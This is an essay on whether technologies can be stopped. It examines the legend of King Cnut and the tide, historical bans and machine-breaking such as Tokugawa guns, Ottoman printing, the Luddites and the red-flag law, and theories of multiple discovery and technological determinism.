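# Technological inevitability and the story of Cnut and the tide: can a technology be stopped?

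## The story of Cnut and what the comparison claims

The Cnut argument is the claim that trying to halt a technology is futile because it will arrive whatever anyone decides. It is named after Cnut (or Canute), the Scandinavian conqueror who became king of all England in 1016 and later also ruled Denmark and Norway. In the version of the story most people know, he sat on a beach and ordered the tide to stay back, but it came in and got him wet. People invoke him when they think someone is trying to stop something unstoppable. A Chief Justice of the United States did so in a 1980 ruling on a patent for a microorganism, as did British lawyers and politicians in 2011 over gossip on Twitter. People who think it pointless to try to slow down artificial intelligence now make the same comparison.

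Restraint is a decision by a government, a company or a scientist not to develop or deploy a technology that they could pursue, for a time or for good. The Cnut argument implies that restraint has drawbacks and no benefits. If the argument is wrong, the people who believe it are giving up a power that they actually have.

### What Henry of Huntingdon wrote

The oldest surviving version of the story is in the *Historia Anglorum*, a Latin history of the English that Henry, archdeacon of Huntingdon, began some time before 1130. *So Far and No Further* (Finlay, 2018) prints the passage in Latin and English. It comes directly after Cnut's death in 1035, in a short review of his reign. Henry writes that no king of such authority had ruled in England before, and that besides his wars Cnut did three magnificent things. He married his daughter to the Roman emperor (a slight exaggeration, since she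 married the emperor's son), he spent his own money to halve the tolls on the road through France to Rome, and he staged the scene on the shore.

At the height of his power, Cnut orders his chair set by the sea as the tide rises. He tells the sea that it is his subject, that he owns the land under his chair, and that nobody has ever resisted him unpunished. He therefore orders it not to come up onto his land or wet his clothes. The sea comes up as usual and soaks his feet and shins. Cnut jumps back and declares that "the power of kings is empty and worthless", and that only God, whose laws heaven, earth and sea obey, deserves the name of king. Around 1140, Henry added a last sentence in which Cnut never wears his gold crown again and places it on an image of the crucified Christ.

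The Latin text mentions no flattering courtiers or any other audience. Cnut speaks to the water, and then to all the inhabitants of the world. Parker, in *Pilgrim and Patron*, also finds no flatterers in the other early version, which appears in a French verse chronicle that Geoffrey Gaimar wrote between about 1135 and 1140. Gaimar's Cnut stands beside the Thames at Westminster, threatens the tide, hits it with his sceptre and waits too long to step back. Then, while his people listen, he promises to go to Rome as a pilgrim.

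The historian Simon Keynes thinks Cnut knew what was going to happen. He told the BBC's *Is King Canute misunderstood?* (2011) that the king is "demonstrating what he knows already". Parker is more careful, because neither early writer gives a motive. Henry's warm approval suggests a planned act of piety, but the words would also fit a proud king who learns his lesson on the spot. Her caution seems to merit more weight than the usual confident correction, because later writers supplied the motive that the early ones left out.

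### Whether it happened

The episode probably did not happen, at least not as Henry tells it. Hudson (2016) notes in *Turning the tide*, an article for the British Library, that there is no evidence before Henry that Cnut ever tried to command the waves. That alone would prove little, since most of what happened in the eleventh century left no record, but two earlier writers had good reason to use the story and did not. The first wrote the *Encomium Emmae Reginae*, a work in praise of Cnut's widow Emma, only a few years after the king's death. This author had watched Cnut weep and beat his breast in the churches of St Omer and described it at length, so a scene of the king humbling himself before the sea would have suited the book well. The second, Goscelin, was a monk who wrote saints' lives in the late eleventh century. He describes Cnut putting his crown on a crucifix at Winchester one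 Easter but does not mention the sea, which suggests that the story about the crown existed before Henry connected it to the tide.

Malcolm Godden, an Oxford scholar of Anglo-Saxon, told the BBC that he regards the story as a twelfth-century legend of a kind that historians of that time were always making up. But Cnut's biographer M. K. Lawson, as Parker reports, suggests that a real "planned act of piety" lies behind it, since the continental rulers whom Cnut wished to emulate staged similar displays. Henry recalled hearing very old men talk, in his childhood, about events of 1002, so a memory of such an act could have reached him by word of mouth. A storyteller could also have borrowed from older tales. Finlay cites one from the Welsh laws, in which several kings sit on a beach to settle who is supreme, and Maelgwn wins because his chair of waxed wings lets him stay when the tide comes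 in.

### How the lesson turned round

Finlay traces the courtiers to David Hume's *History of England* (1762). That is too late. An answer on the question-and-answer site Literature Stack Exchange sets out the versions in order, and they show the motive growing by stages:

- Robert Fabyan (1516) has Cnut come home from Rome full of pride, and puts the scene "in time of" that pride.
- Raphael Holinshed (1577) makes the pride the cause of the command.
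- John Norden (1593) explains the pride: sycophants had talked the king into thinking himself a god.
- Richard Baker (1643) keeps the flatterers but has Cnut see through them, and the wetting becomes a lesson for their benefit.
- Hume adds that Cnut only pretended to expect the sea's obedience.

Holinshed's *Chronicles* also include a rival account, credited to the Italian historian Polydore Vergil, in which a gentleman calls the king ruler of men, sea and land, and Cnut stages the scene to shame him. Both the arrogant Cnut and the wise one were in print by the end of the sixteenth century, so the arrogant version is not a recent mistake by journalists.

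The proverb, though, preserves the foolish Cnut. When the footballer Ryan Giggs went to court in 2011 to keep his private life out of the news, a media lawyer called him "the King Canute of football" for trying to stop an unstoppable tide of information. Two years later the prime minister, David Cameron, said that people had warned him he could as easily legislate for the tides as for the internet. Keynes, who used to collect such examples, complains that they reverse the meaning of Henry's account and that corrections have no effect. The Stack Exchange answer plausibly explains that people keep reinventing the foolish Cnut without getting him from books. Somebody mentions Cnut as an example of events beyond human control, and a listener who doesn't know the story assumes the king thought he could stop the tide.

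The Cnut argument doesn't depend on whether the king foolishly believed he could stop the tide or was teaching others that he couldn't. It relies only on the tide coming in.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The technology is possible.
2. Enough actors (states, firms, researchers) want it to keep working towards it.
3. No authority can bind them all.
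4. So restraint changes nothing.

Some critics deny the first premise and argue that the technology will not work, or not well enough to matter. This may be true of a given technology, but it is an odd argument for restraint, because if a machine was never going to work, the people who banned it cannot claim credit for its absence.

An attack on the second premise is more interesting, because demand can fade when costs rise, a cheaper substitute appears, customers are disgusted, or insurers become wary. Restraint can also reduce demand. A ban that closes the largest market for a product removes much of the reason to invest in it, even for firms the ban does not cover. A defender of the argument will answer that some demand is too strong to fade in this way, especially demand for a military or commercial advantage. That claim is about particular technologies, so it has to be checked for each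 one.

It may well be true, as the third premise says, that nobody can bind everyone who wants a technology. But most of those who want it cannot build it. If only a few have the money and skill, an agreement among them may be enough to stop it. Control of a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers, may also be enough. One objection is that knowledge spreads and costs fall, so the few become many. This reply to the third premise may therefore hold for ten years but not for thirty.

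The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Even if the first three statements are all true, they show at most that somebody somewhere will eventually have the technology. "Restraint changes nothing" is a much stronger claim, and it needs a further premise that people seldom state: whenever somebody holds back, somebody else does what they would have done, at the same speed and in the same way.

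Two familiar observations seem to supply that premise. The first is multiple discovery, where two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. If several inventors were close, losing one of them would have made little difference. But this is evidence about losing one inventor while the others carry on, and much weaker evidence about what happens if all of them stop or the funding stops.

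The second is the race argument, that whoever holds back only hands the technology to a rival. This is often a serious worry, but it conflicts with the conclusion it is supposed to support, that restraint is futile. If one side's restraint does harm by deciding who gets the technology first, then restraint has an effect, and perhaps a very important one.

### Four things the comparison runs together

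The comparison is appealing partly because a tide simply comes in or doesn't. Trying to stop a technology can mean several different things, and "you can't stop it" may be true of one and false of another.

A ban that fails to stop a technology may still slow it. Holding back the tide for an hour would have gained Cnut almost nothing, but delaying a dangerous technology by twenty years could be very valuable if people used the time to make it safer or to write laws for it. If they didn't, the delay would be worth very little.

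Invention is different from deployment. Once people know how to do something, it is very hard to make them all forget, but they won't necessarily do it, sell it or allow it.

A national ban may rid one country of a technology while other countries keep using it. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the harm crosses borders. A national ban is enough if a machine deafens people nearby, but it may do almost nothing about a germ that spreads from country to country.

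Finally, saying that something will happen is different from saying that nobody can influence it. Everyone will die, but doctors still affect when. Ancient philosophers called this confusion the idle argument: if a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the doctor's visit might be fated too, as part of how the man recovers. Likewise, a confident forecast that a technology will arrive may be based partly on the expectation that people will fund it, in which case it is hardly a reason to think their decisions don't matter.

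The claim that a technology will arrive "sooner or later" can never be proven wrong, because someone could still build a technology that doesn't exist yet. The claim can be tested only if it includes a deadline.

### How much a technology is like a tide

The moon pulls on the sea whatever anybody thinks about it, but a technology depends on people who write proposals, approve budgets, hire engineers and buy the product, and it would stop if they all stopped. The political scientist Colin Hay drew the same distinction in *King Canute and the ‘Problem’ of Structure and Agency* (2009), which uses the familiar tale, in which natural forces seem to defeat a human will, to draw lessons for the study of politics. In passages quoted in a blog post, *You Canute be serious! On Heresthetics, floods and much more* (2016), he asks political analysts to clearly separate what people can do about physical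 structures from what they can do about social ones. Pleasants (2009), in *Structure, Agency and Ontological Confusion*, replied that the article yields no valuable general insight into structure and agency. That may be right, but the distinction between the sea and society, which is the part that matters here, survives the criticism.

However, people who use the comparison are seldom talking about everyone stopping at once. They are talking about one firm or one state, to which the conduct of all the others can look like a tide, because the others don't need its permission to continue.

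How well the comparison fits depends on how much of the work the firm does. Suppose twenty equal firms share what they learn and would finish a machine together in ten years. If one quits, the other nineteen need about ten and a half years, and the firm that quit might reasonably doubt that it was worth doing. If there are only two firms and one quits, the machine takes twenty years instead of ten. If every firm quits, there is no machine. These figures assume that the remaining firms neither hire the departing firm's staff nor slow down because they have one less competitor, though either could happen. If the firms instead work alone and in secret, the first machine is delayed only if the leader quits, and then by the length of its lead.

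A small follower may be right to feel, like Cnut, powerless to stop what is coming, but a leader is usually wrong to feel that way. A thousand small followers may each be right that they can't stop a technology alone, even though their combined actions are what drive it forward.

Two more differences weaken the analogy. First, rivals respond to one another, while the sea does not respond to the king. Rivals may copy a competitor's restraint, exploit it, or agree to match it if somebody offers a way to check. Hay uses William Riker's term "heresthetician" for someone who changes the strategic situation so that his own aims become easier to reach. Diplomats often try to do this with other governments, and sometimes fail, but nobody can do it with the tide. Second, expectations can affect whether a technology gets built, while expecting a high tide does not make it higher. If each firm builds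 a machine because it expects the others to, that expectation helps drive the building, and telling everyone that the machine is unstoppable makes it slightly harder to stop.

People have more choice about even real tides than the proverb suggests. Gaimar set his version of the story on the Thames at Westminster. Although engineers can't stop the sea from rising, they now close a barrier downstream when a dangerous surge is coming, which keeps the water out of Westminster.

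### How to grade a case

History is full of attempts to ban, postpone or fence in a technology, and it is easy to pick the ones that suit. A fair test has to put the same questions to each case and use the same grades. Four grades will do:

- **Prevented:** nobody ever builds the technology, or nobody ever uses it.
- **Delayed:** it arrives later than it would have done.
- **Confined:** it exists, but only in some places or for some uses.
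- **Unaffected:** there is no visible change.

A case can receive two of these grades at once, and different grades in different places. The grades also depend on what would have happened without the ban, treaty or protest, which nobody can observe. We can only estimate that outcome from neighbours that had no ban, from how fast the technology was spreading beforehand, and from what people were willing to pay for it.

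The four questions are:

1. What exactly did the ban (or treaty, or protest) forbid?
2. Who still wanted the technology?
3. What happened to its date and its spread?
4. What caused that result?

The second question is meant to identify easy victories, since a ban on something nobody wants will always look like a success. The fourth is included because a technology can disappear after a ban for unrelated reasons.

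In an invented example, three countries share a coast, and somebody develops a fishing net that can empty a bay in a night. One of the countries, Norland, bans using the net in its waters, but not making or selling it. Fishermen in all three countries want the net badly. Norland's neighbours start using it that same year, and it appears in Norland eleven years later, when the law lapses. Port inspectors catch and fine people under the ban, so the law has some force, but for the first four years no Norland crew could have afforded the net anyway.

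The law, then, had no effect on the net across the coast as a whole. It delayed the net in Norland's waters by about seven years rather than eleven, and during that time the net was used only on the neighbours' side. Whether the delay was worth the trouble depends on whether the fish migrate. Norland kept its stocks for seven extra years if the fish stay in their own bays, but if they migrate, its neighbours caught them.

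## Bans and machine-breaking before 1900

People who think a society can stop a technology often cite the Japanese, who supposedly gave up guns for two centuries. People who think it can't usually cite the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England and lost. Both sides also cite printing in the Ottoman Empire and motor cars in Victorian Britain, as proof either that a government can hold a technology back or that it only hurts its own people by trying. In all four cases the machine already existed, partly because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built.

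### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths copied the guns and improved them, inventing, for example, a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire a matchlock (a gun set off by a burning cord) in the rain. By 1575 guns had proved more effective than swords in battle. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 for more than two hundred years, until an American naval squadron under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this turn away from guns "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

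Perrin offers Japan's experience as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons, in a passage reproduced in an online library of the Nippon Foundation. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved another of Perrin's conclusions, that a country can be prosperous and civilized without economic growth. The book still reached classrooms. A course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) directly contradicted the Cnut argument, teaching that Japan "was able to turn back the tide of progress on the gun".

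Most historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018) sets out their case in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588 Hideyoshi Toyotomi, the warlord who unified the country, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the next article of the same order mentions only swords, and officials mostly enforced rules about who could wear one in public, because the aim was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Other orders explicitly let peasants keep guns for shooting boar and deer. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, also left guns in the villages.

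Surviving counts suggest that Japan had not given up guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after the date Perrin gives for the Japanese turning away from them. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. After a rising of some 14,000 peasants in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his area, but his successor returned them in 1639.

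The authorities did restrict shooting people, quite successfully. Under an ordinance of 1610, if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water, the government would kill everyone in the village. Villages also licensed guns themselves. One refused to renew a man's permission to use his gun because the villagers thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody more trustworthy. Peasants who took guns to a protest generally fired them as signals, and lords generally did not fire on peasants.

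The blogger lupusyonderboy defends Perrin in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*. The blogger admits to being no expert but thinks the critics jump too quickly from saying that Perrin got the causes wrong to saying that Japan never abandoned firearms. This objection has some merit. Counts of hunting guns in villages refute the claim that Japan was nearly gun-free, but they are weak evidence of whether armies kept developing the weapon. Armies mostly did not, and Japanese gunsmiths were still making matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced them.

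Peace probably explains most of that. The shoguns had no serious rival at home and kept foreign contact to a minimum, so nobody in Japan was likely to lose a war for lack of better guns. Enomoto makes a similar point about the villagers, who had less reason to carry weapons once their lords dealt with bandits and hostile neighbours. If hardly anyone wanted better guns, a ban can't be the main reason there weren't any.

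The arrangement ended when foreign warships gave the Japanese a reason to want modern weapons again. The shogunate fell, and in 1872 the new government required licences for military-style guns but not for hunting guns. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern law to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to the shoguns. The occupation made a reluctant Japanese government disarm its citizens, and by the end of March 1946 the government had collected 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting rifles.

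Gun ownership was largely unaffected, and guns were used only for hunting, pest control and signalling. Improvements to guns were delayed, perhaps by two centuries, but mainly because of peace and isolation.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing became common in Europe in the early sixteenth century but took off in the Middle East only in the nineteenth. Schwartz, in *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, puts the gap at 400 years. The traditional explanation is that two Ottoman sultans, usually named as Bayezid II and Selim I, banned the printing press. If they did, the bans would be the most impressive act of restraint before 1900, because the Ottomans' European neighbours were printing the whole time.

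The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is thin. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the book historian Kathryn Schwartz traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted and twentieth-century historians came to treat as settled fact. She concludes that the available sources do not support the claim, in a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). European scholars had assumed that something must be wrong with a society that didn't print, and a ban was a convenient explanation.

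A decree could have been lost, but Jewish printers were working in the empire long before any Muslim press opened, so a ban could not have covered everyone. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early reference to a ban may concern only a rule against non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims.

There is better evidence from 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III openly approved of printing in a decree in favour of a press run by the scholar İbrahim Müteferrika. The decree, as Ayalon describes it in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, lists as many as ten benefits of printing and predicts that books will become numerous, but they did not. Müteferrika kept the press going with great effort from 1729 to 1742, and Ayalon dates the real start of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth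 century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, the sultan's approval should have made much more difference.

There are several other explanations for the late start. An early European report quoted by Pearse claims that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. This describes reluctance rather than a law, and it wouldn't explain the lack of printed books on other subjects. Arabic letters join up and change shape, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin letters, which makes a press expensive to equip. The empire also already had a working book trade. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* describes how government printing joined the old manuscript industry in Cairo in the 1820s, followed by private presses in the 1850s. A podcast, *History of Science, Ottoman or Otherwise*, presents her account as one of slow additions to existing ways of making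 books, not of an "unstoppable" modern force.

The press clearly arrived late, and for a long time mostly religious minorities used it. But nobody has shown that a ban caused this, so the case can't be graded as restraint. It shows why the fourth question, about causes, matters. People assumed that someone must have banned the press because it was absent, then cited the supposed ban as evidence of what bans can do.

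### The Luddites and the Swing rioters

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, a type of knitting machine about two centuries old. The knitters made their living from these frames and did not want to abolish them. They objected to employers who cut their rates, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. In 1812 the knitters also asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill.

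Some of the other machine-breakers did want to get rid of a machine. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, broke the shearing frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms.

In response to the Luddites, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers into the affected counties, and the authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813. The machines kept spreading, although the Luddites sometimes drove an employer away. After a raid in 1816 wrecked his lace machines at Loughborough, John Heathcoat moved his business to Tiverton in Devon and carried on there.

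"Luddite" became a word for futility because the machines spread anyway, and because people forgot what most of the knitters had asked for. Frost, in *The Swing riots that helped change England*, an openly partisan article in the left-wing *Morning Star*, complains that the press of the time portrayed machine-breakers as unthinking rioters and that the name is still a term of abuse. The insult usually combines two claims, that nobody can stop the machine and that only a fool would want to. The novelist Stephen King has paired the Luddites with Canute for the same purpose. But the spread of knitting machines hardly proves that asking for better wages and better stockings was futile. The knitters failed to get Parliament's help, but that political decision might have gone the other way.

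The Swing riots, named after the equally fictional Captain Swing, offer better evidence about delay. They were about threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husk. Farm labourers did this by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it could supply up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

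Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents of unrest across 45 counties, beginning in Kent in August 1830. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

To find out whether the machines were to blame, the two economists searched old newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines. They found riots in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a known machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one. Since restless parishes might have happened to be the ones that bought machines, the economists also compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so light-soil parishes had more machines for reasons unrelated to the mood of the labourers. Those parishes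 also had more riots in 1830 to 1832, but not before. Near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong.

An earlier version of the same study, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), reported that in areas hit by the riots, the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting "slowed down for decades thereafter". If so, the rioters got some of what they wanted even though they lost every confrontation with the army.

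The claim that riots kept machines away needs caution, since it is missing from the abstract and conclusions of the 2020 article, which is about what caused the riots. The comparison of soils shows that machines led to riots, but does not by itself show that riots deterred farmers from buying them. Riots were worse where enclosure, the fencing-off of common land, had left labourers with nothing but their wages. Labour was probably cheap in such places, so farmers had less reason to buy machines even without riots. Still, a farmer who expected arson had a clear reason to put off buying a machine, and Caprettini and Voth think that fear of protest did hold some farmers back. They mention one in Oxfordshire who had so many surplus labourers that he set them to dig with spades instead of using a plough.

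The Luddites' attacks did not affect the country's overall use of the machines they targeted, though some of the machines were moved. Riots probably delayed the adoption of the threshing machine for an uncertain length of time in the districts where they took place, but it became ordinary equipment on English farms later in the century.

### The red flag and the motor car

Britain's red-flag law, famous for obstructing the petrol car, was passed before the petrol car existed. Parliament first set rules for steam engines on the roads in 1861, with a speed limit of 10 miles an hour, according to Public Record Office Victoria. The Locomotive Act of 1865 cut the limit to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

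The Independent reports that operators of horse-drawn carriages and the railways lobbied hard for the Act, and that it was written with heavy traction engines in mind. These businesses may also have been afraid of steam carriages. Kyprianou's claim, in a blog post for the Open University's law school, that they were afraid of the automobile can't be quite right, because Carl Benz did not patent his motor car until 1886. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Clifden told the House of Lords in 1896 that he had seen many experiments with light road engines thirty or forty years earlier and had ridden in one himself. If the Act stopped anything in its infancy, it was probably these light engines, though nobody knows how far they would have got.

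Sources disagree about how long the flag was required. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says that an Act of 1878 reduced the distance to 20 yards and let local authorities decide whether to insist on a flag. Because the law set no minimum size, Henry Hewetson, Benz's agent in England, sent his small son ahead with an inch of red ribbon on a pencil, which infuriated the police. Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Flag* (2014) says the flag requirement ended entirely in 1878, but Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the 1896 bill, told the Commons that the law still required one.

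Lord Harris, who introduced the bill in the Lords, thought the worst obstacle for motorists was the definition of a locomotive, not the flag. The courts had applied it to anything not moved by a horse or a man's legs, including a motorised tricycle, so a light car needed the same crew as a steam engine and had the same speed limit. In January 1896 a constable in Kent stopped Walter Arnold in a Benz he had imported from Germany, and Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4. In the popular version, Arnold was doing 8 miles an hour and the constable chased him on a bicycle, but Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* could not corroborate either detail.

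By then cars were in use in France, Germany and America. Chaplin admitted in the Commons, according to Hansard, that England was "greatly behind" and that he had heard foreigners held all the chief patents. Another member, Mundella, complained that Britain had handicapped itself in the same way with electricity and the telephone. Both men were arguing for a bill, so they had reason to blame the existing law. France and Germany might have led anyway, since German engineers built the first successful petrol cars. But Britain was a rich industrial country with hardly any cars, while others that allowed them had many more, and this is good evidence that the law made some difference.

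Parliament gave way that summer with the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, which exempted vehicles weighing less than three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. The old rules had therefore delayed the motor car in Britain by at most ten years, counting from Benz's patent, and probably by less, since few people anywhere were buying cars in the 1880s. As far as anyone can tell, they did not affect the car elsewhere. Much of the development that might have happened in Britain happened abroad.

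The delay did not help Parliament much either. Harris admitted that his department was "legislating somewhat in the dark", because Britain had no experience with light motor vehicles. The old law had prevented the country from gaining that experience, which would have helped Parliament write a better law.

### How far one ruler or one trade could reach

Parliament could decide roughly when people in Britain got the motor car, but it could not stop Germans from building cars, so delay meant buying them from abroad. The shoguns were in a much stronger position because, for two centuries, almost everyone who could have taken advantage of Japan's old-fashioned guns was either their subject or too far away for it to be worth the effort. They owed this position as much to luck as to policy, and they lost it when steamships made the ocean easier to cross.

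The rioters had no governing power, but they could make a machine dangerous to own in their own district. That was enough to drive out a lace factory and perhaps to deter many farmers from using one. But cloth and grain from districts with machines sold in the same markets as theirs, and pushed down the price of handwork even in parishes without machines. To escape that, they would have needed either a national law, which the knitters asked for and didn't get, or a way to protect their incomes that didn't depend on keeping the machines out.

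## How inevitability became a theory of technology, 1922 to 2015

Nineteenth-century machine-breakers and ministers argued about particular machines, and twentieth-century sociologists, historians and economists turned their quarrel into a general theory. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. It combines a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does to people. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal lords and the steam-mill gives you industrial capitalists is about what technology does. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, treats that remark as the start of the modern debate. The Cnut argument, however, needs only the claim about where technology comes from. Someone could agree with Marx that steam-mills made capitalists and still think that people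 could have stopped the steam-mill.

### The list of 148

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his co-author Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people seemed to have made independently. They had drawn the list from histories of science and engineering. Four men discovered sunspots in 1611. Adams in England and Le Verrier in France each worked out where Neptune had to be. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other.

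Ogburn's explanation was that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The telegraph used batteries, coils and circuits that other people had developed, and its code had forerunners in the alphabet and in signalling. Need alone does not produce an invention. People in earlier centuries wanted faster transport, and wanted their babies to live, at least as much as people did in 1922, but they lacked the parts. Once a society has both boats and steam engines, somebody will probably put an engine in a boat. Talent matters too, but there are always a few very able people, so Ogburn put more weight on what they had to work with.

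He did not claim that every invention is inevitable. The wheel puzzled him because people had probably invented it only once, and he could not say what conditions would have made it inevitable. His influence was large. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of his work, ranks him as high in the sociology of technology as Robert Merton in the sociology of science.

Nobody knows how many inventions Ogburn and Thomas would have had to check to find 148 matches, so we can't use their list to estimate what share of inventions have more than one inventor. Matches are also easy to find if the descriptions are broad enough. They list the flying machine as claimed by both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, although Langley's machines of the 1890s were unmanned models. Ogburn dismissed inventions made only once, arguing that nobody has a reason to invent something again once it is well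 known. That is true, but it means that no such invention could ever count against the theory. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' objection that the theory doesn't explain these one-time discoveries.

In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that every scientific discovery is in principle a "multiple", one made independently by more than one person, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The best evidence for this comes from discoveries that scientists left unpublished. Henry Cavendish did not publish many of his, and other people made them again without knowing about his work. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber went on to examine 264 multiples in detail, 179 of which involved just two discoverers.

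The dates in the 1922 list give a rough idea of how long the world would have waited if the first discoverer had never lived. For oxygen and the telephone, it would have waited hardly any time. But Ogburn and Thomas date the inverse-square law to 1666 for Newton and 1684 for Halley. They date Mendel's results on heredity to 1865, and three others reached them only in 1900. They thought cases like Mendel's had special explanations. Even so, the wait for a second discoverer varies from hours to decades in the list that people most often cite for inevitability.

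Merton himself attached conditions to the theory. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he writes that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. (He adds that people kept rediscovering this idea too, among them Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.) A ban can greatly reduce the number of people working on a problem, though it can do little about the knowledge that has already accumulated.

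Merton was concerned with funding rather than bans. Officials in several countries wanted to stop paying different laboratories to do the same work, and he thought this could backfire. Historians record who made a discovery but usually not who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem before one is likely to solve it in a given time. If funders kept reducing the number working on a problem, Merton warned, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for a while. A ban tries to produce the same result deliberately.

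### How long "eventually" can be

The number of teams working on a technology can greatly affect how long it takes to arrive. Suppose 20 teams are trying to build a machine, and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in any year. Together they average one success a year, so the average wait is one year. If a ban closes 18 of the teams, the remaining two average 0.1 successes a year, and the average wait rises to ten years.

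If *r* is the combined rate, the chance that somebody succeeds within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. For two teams over 50 years, *rt* is 5, so the chance of success is about 99 percent.

| Teams left | Average wait | Success within 10 years | Success within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 years | 63% | 99% |
| 1 | 20 years | 39% | 92% |
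| 0 | no success | 0% | 0% |

So the machine can be almost certain to arrive within 50 years even if the ban delays it by about nine years.

Nine years is an average, and any single ban may do much better or worse. The chance that one of the two remaining teams succeeds in the first year is nearly one in ten, and the ban would then look like a complete failure. This is a reason not to conclude too much from any one historical case.

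The example assumes that the teams are independent, so that one team's progress is unrelated to another's. Real teams may all be waiting for the same missing part. Twenty teams would then be hardly faster than two, so closing 18 would achieve little. Or the teams may learn from one another. Closing 18 would then also slow the remaining two, and the ban would achieve more than the table shows.

It also assumes that the work never gets easier, which is usually false. Ogburn cautiously compared the growth of inventions to compound interest, because each new invention gives inventors more to work with. The historian Henry Adams was less cautious. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of predictions about AI, recounts how in 1904 he derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal mining, and later predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line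 to infinity".

In a milder version of the example, progress in other fields doubles each team's yearly odds every ten years. The average wait for the two remaining teams falls from ten years to just under seven, and the chance of success reaches 99 percent after about 21 years instead of 46. The ban still delays the machine by almost six years on average, since all 20 teams would have needed a little less than a year. Accumulating knowledge therefore shortens the delay, with the largest effect on long delays.

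The odds can also fall. If specialists retire without training successors, suppliers close and students choose other subjects, each team's chances might halve every decade instead of doubling. There would then be about a 24 percent chance that neither team ever succeeds. Eventual success is almost certain only if the effort doesn't fade too quickly.

The same arithmetic helps explain the long lists of multiples. With 20 teams, there is about a 21 percent chance that a second team will succeed within three months of the first, perhaps before hearing the news, compared with about 1 percent when there are only two teams. Near-simultaneous discoveries should therefore come mostly from crowded fields, so they are weak evidence about a field that a ban or a lack of money has nearly emptied.

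### Machines that seem to run themselves

While Ogburn and Merton explained why inventions appear, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul tried to explain why people find them so hard to refuse. *The Technological Society* (1954 in French, 1964 in English) is about "technique", his term for every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including machines and methods of administration and propaganda. He argued that if one method measurably beats the others, anyone who picks a different one looks irrational, so in practice nobody chooses. The new method then causes problems, which people try to solve with further techniques.

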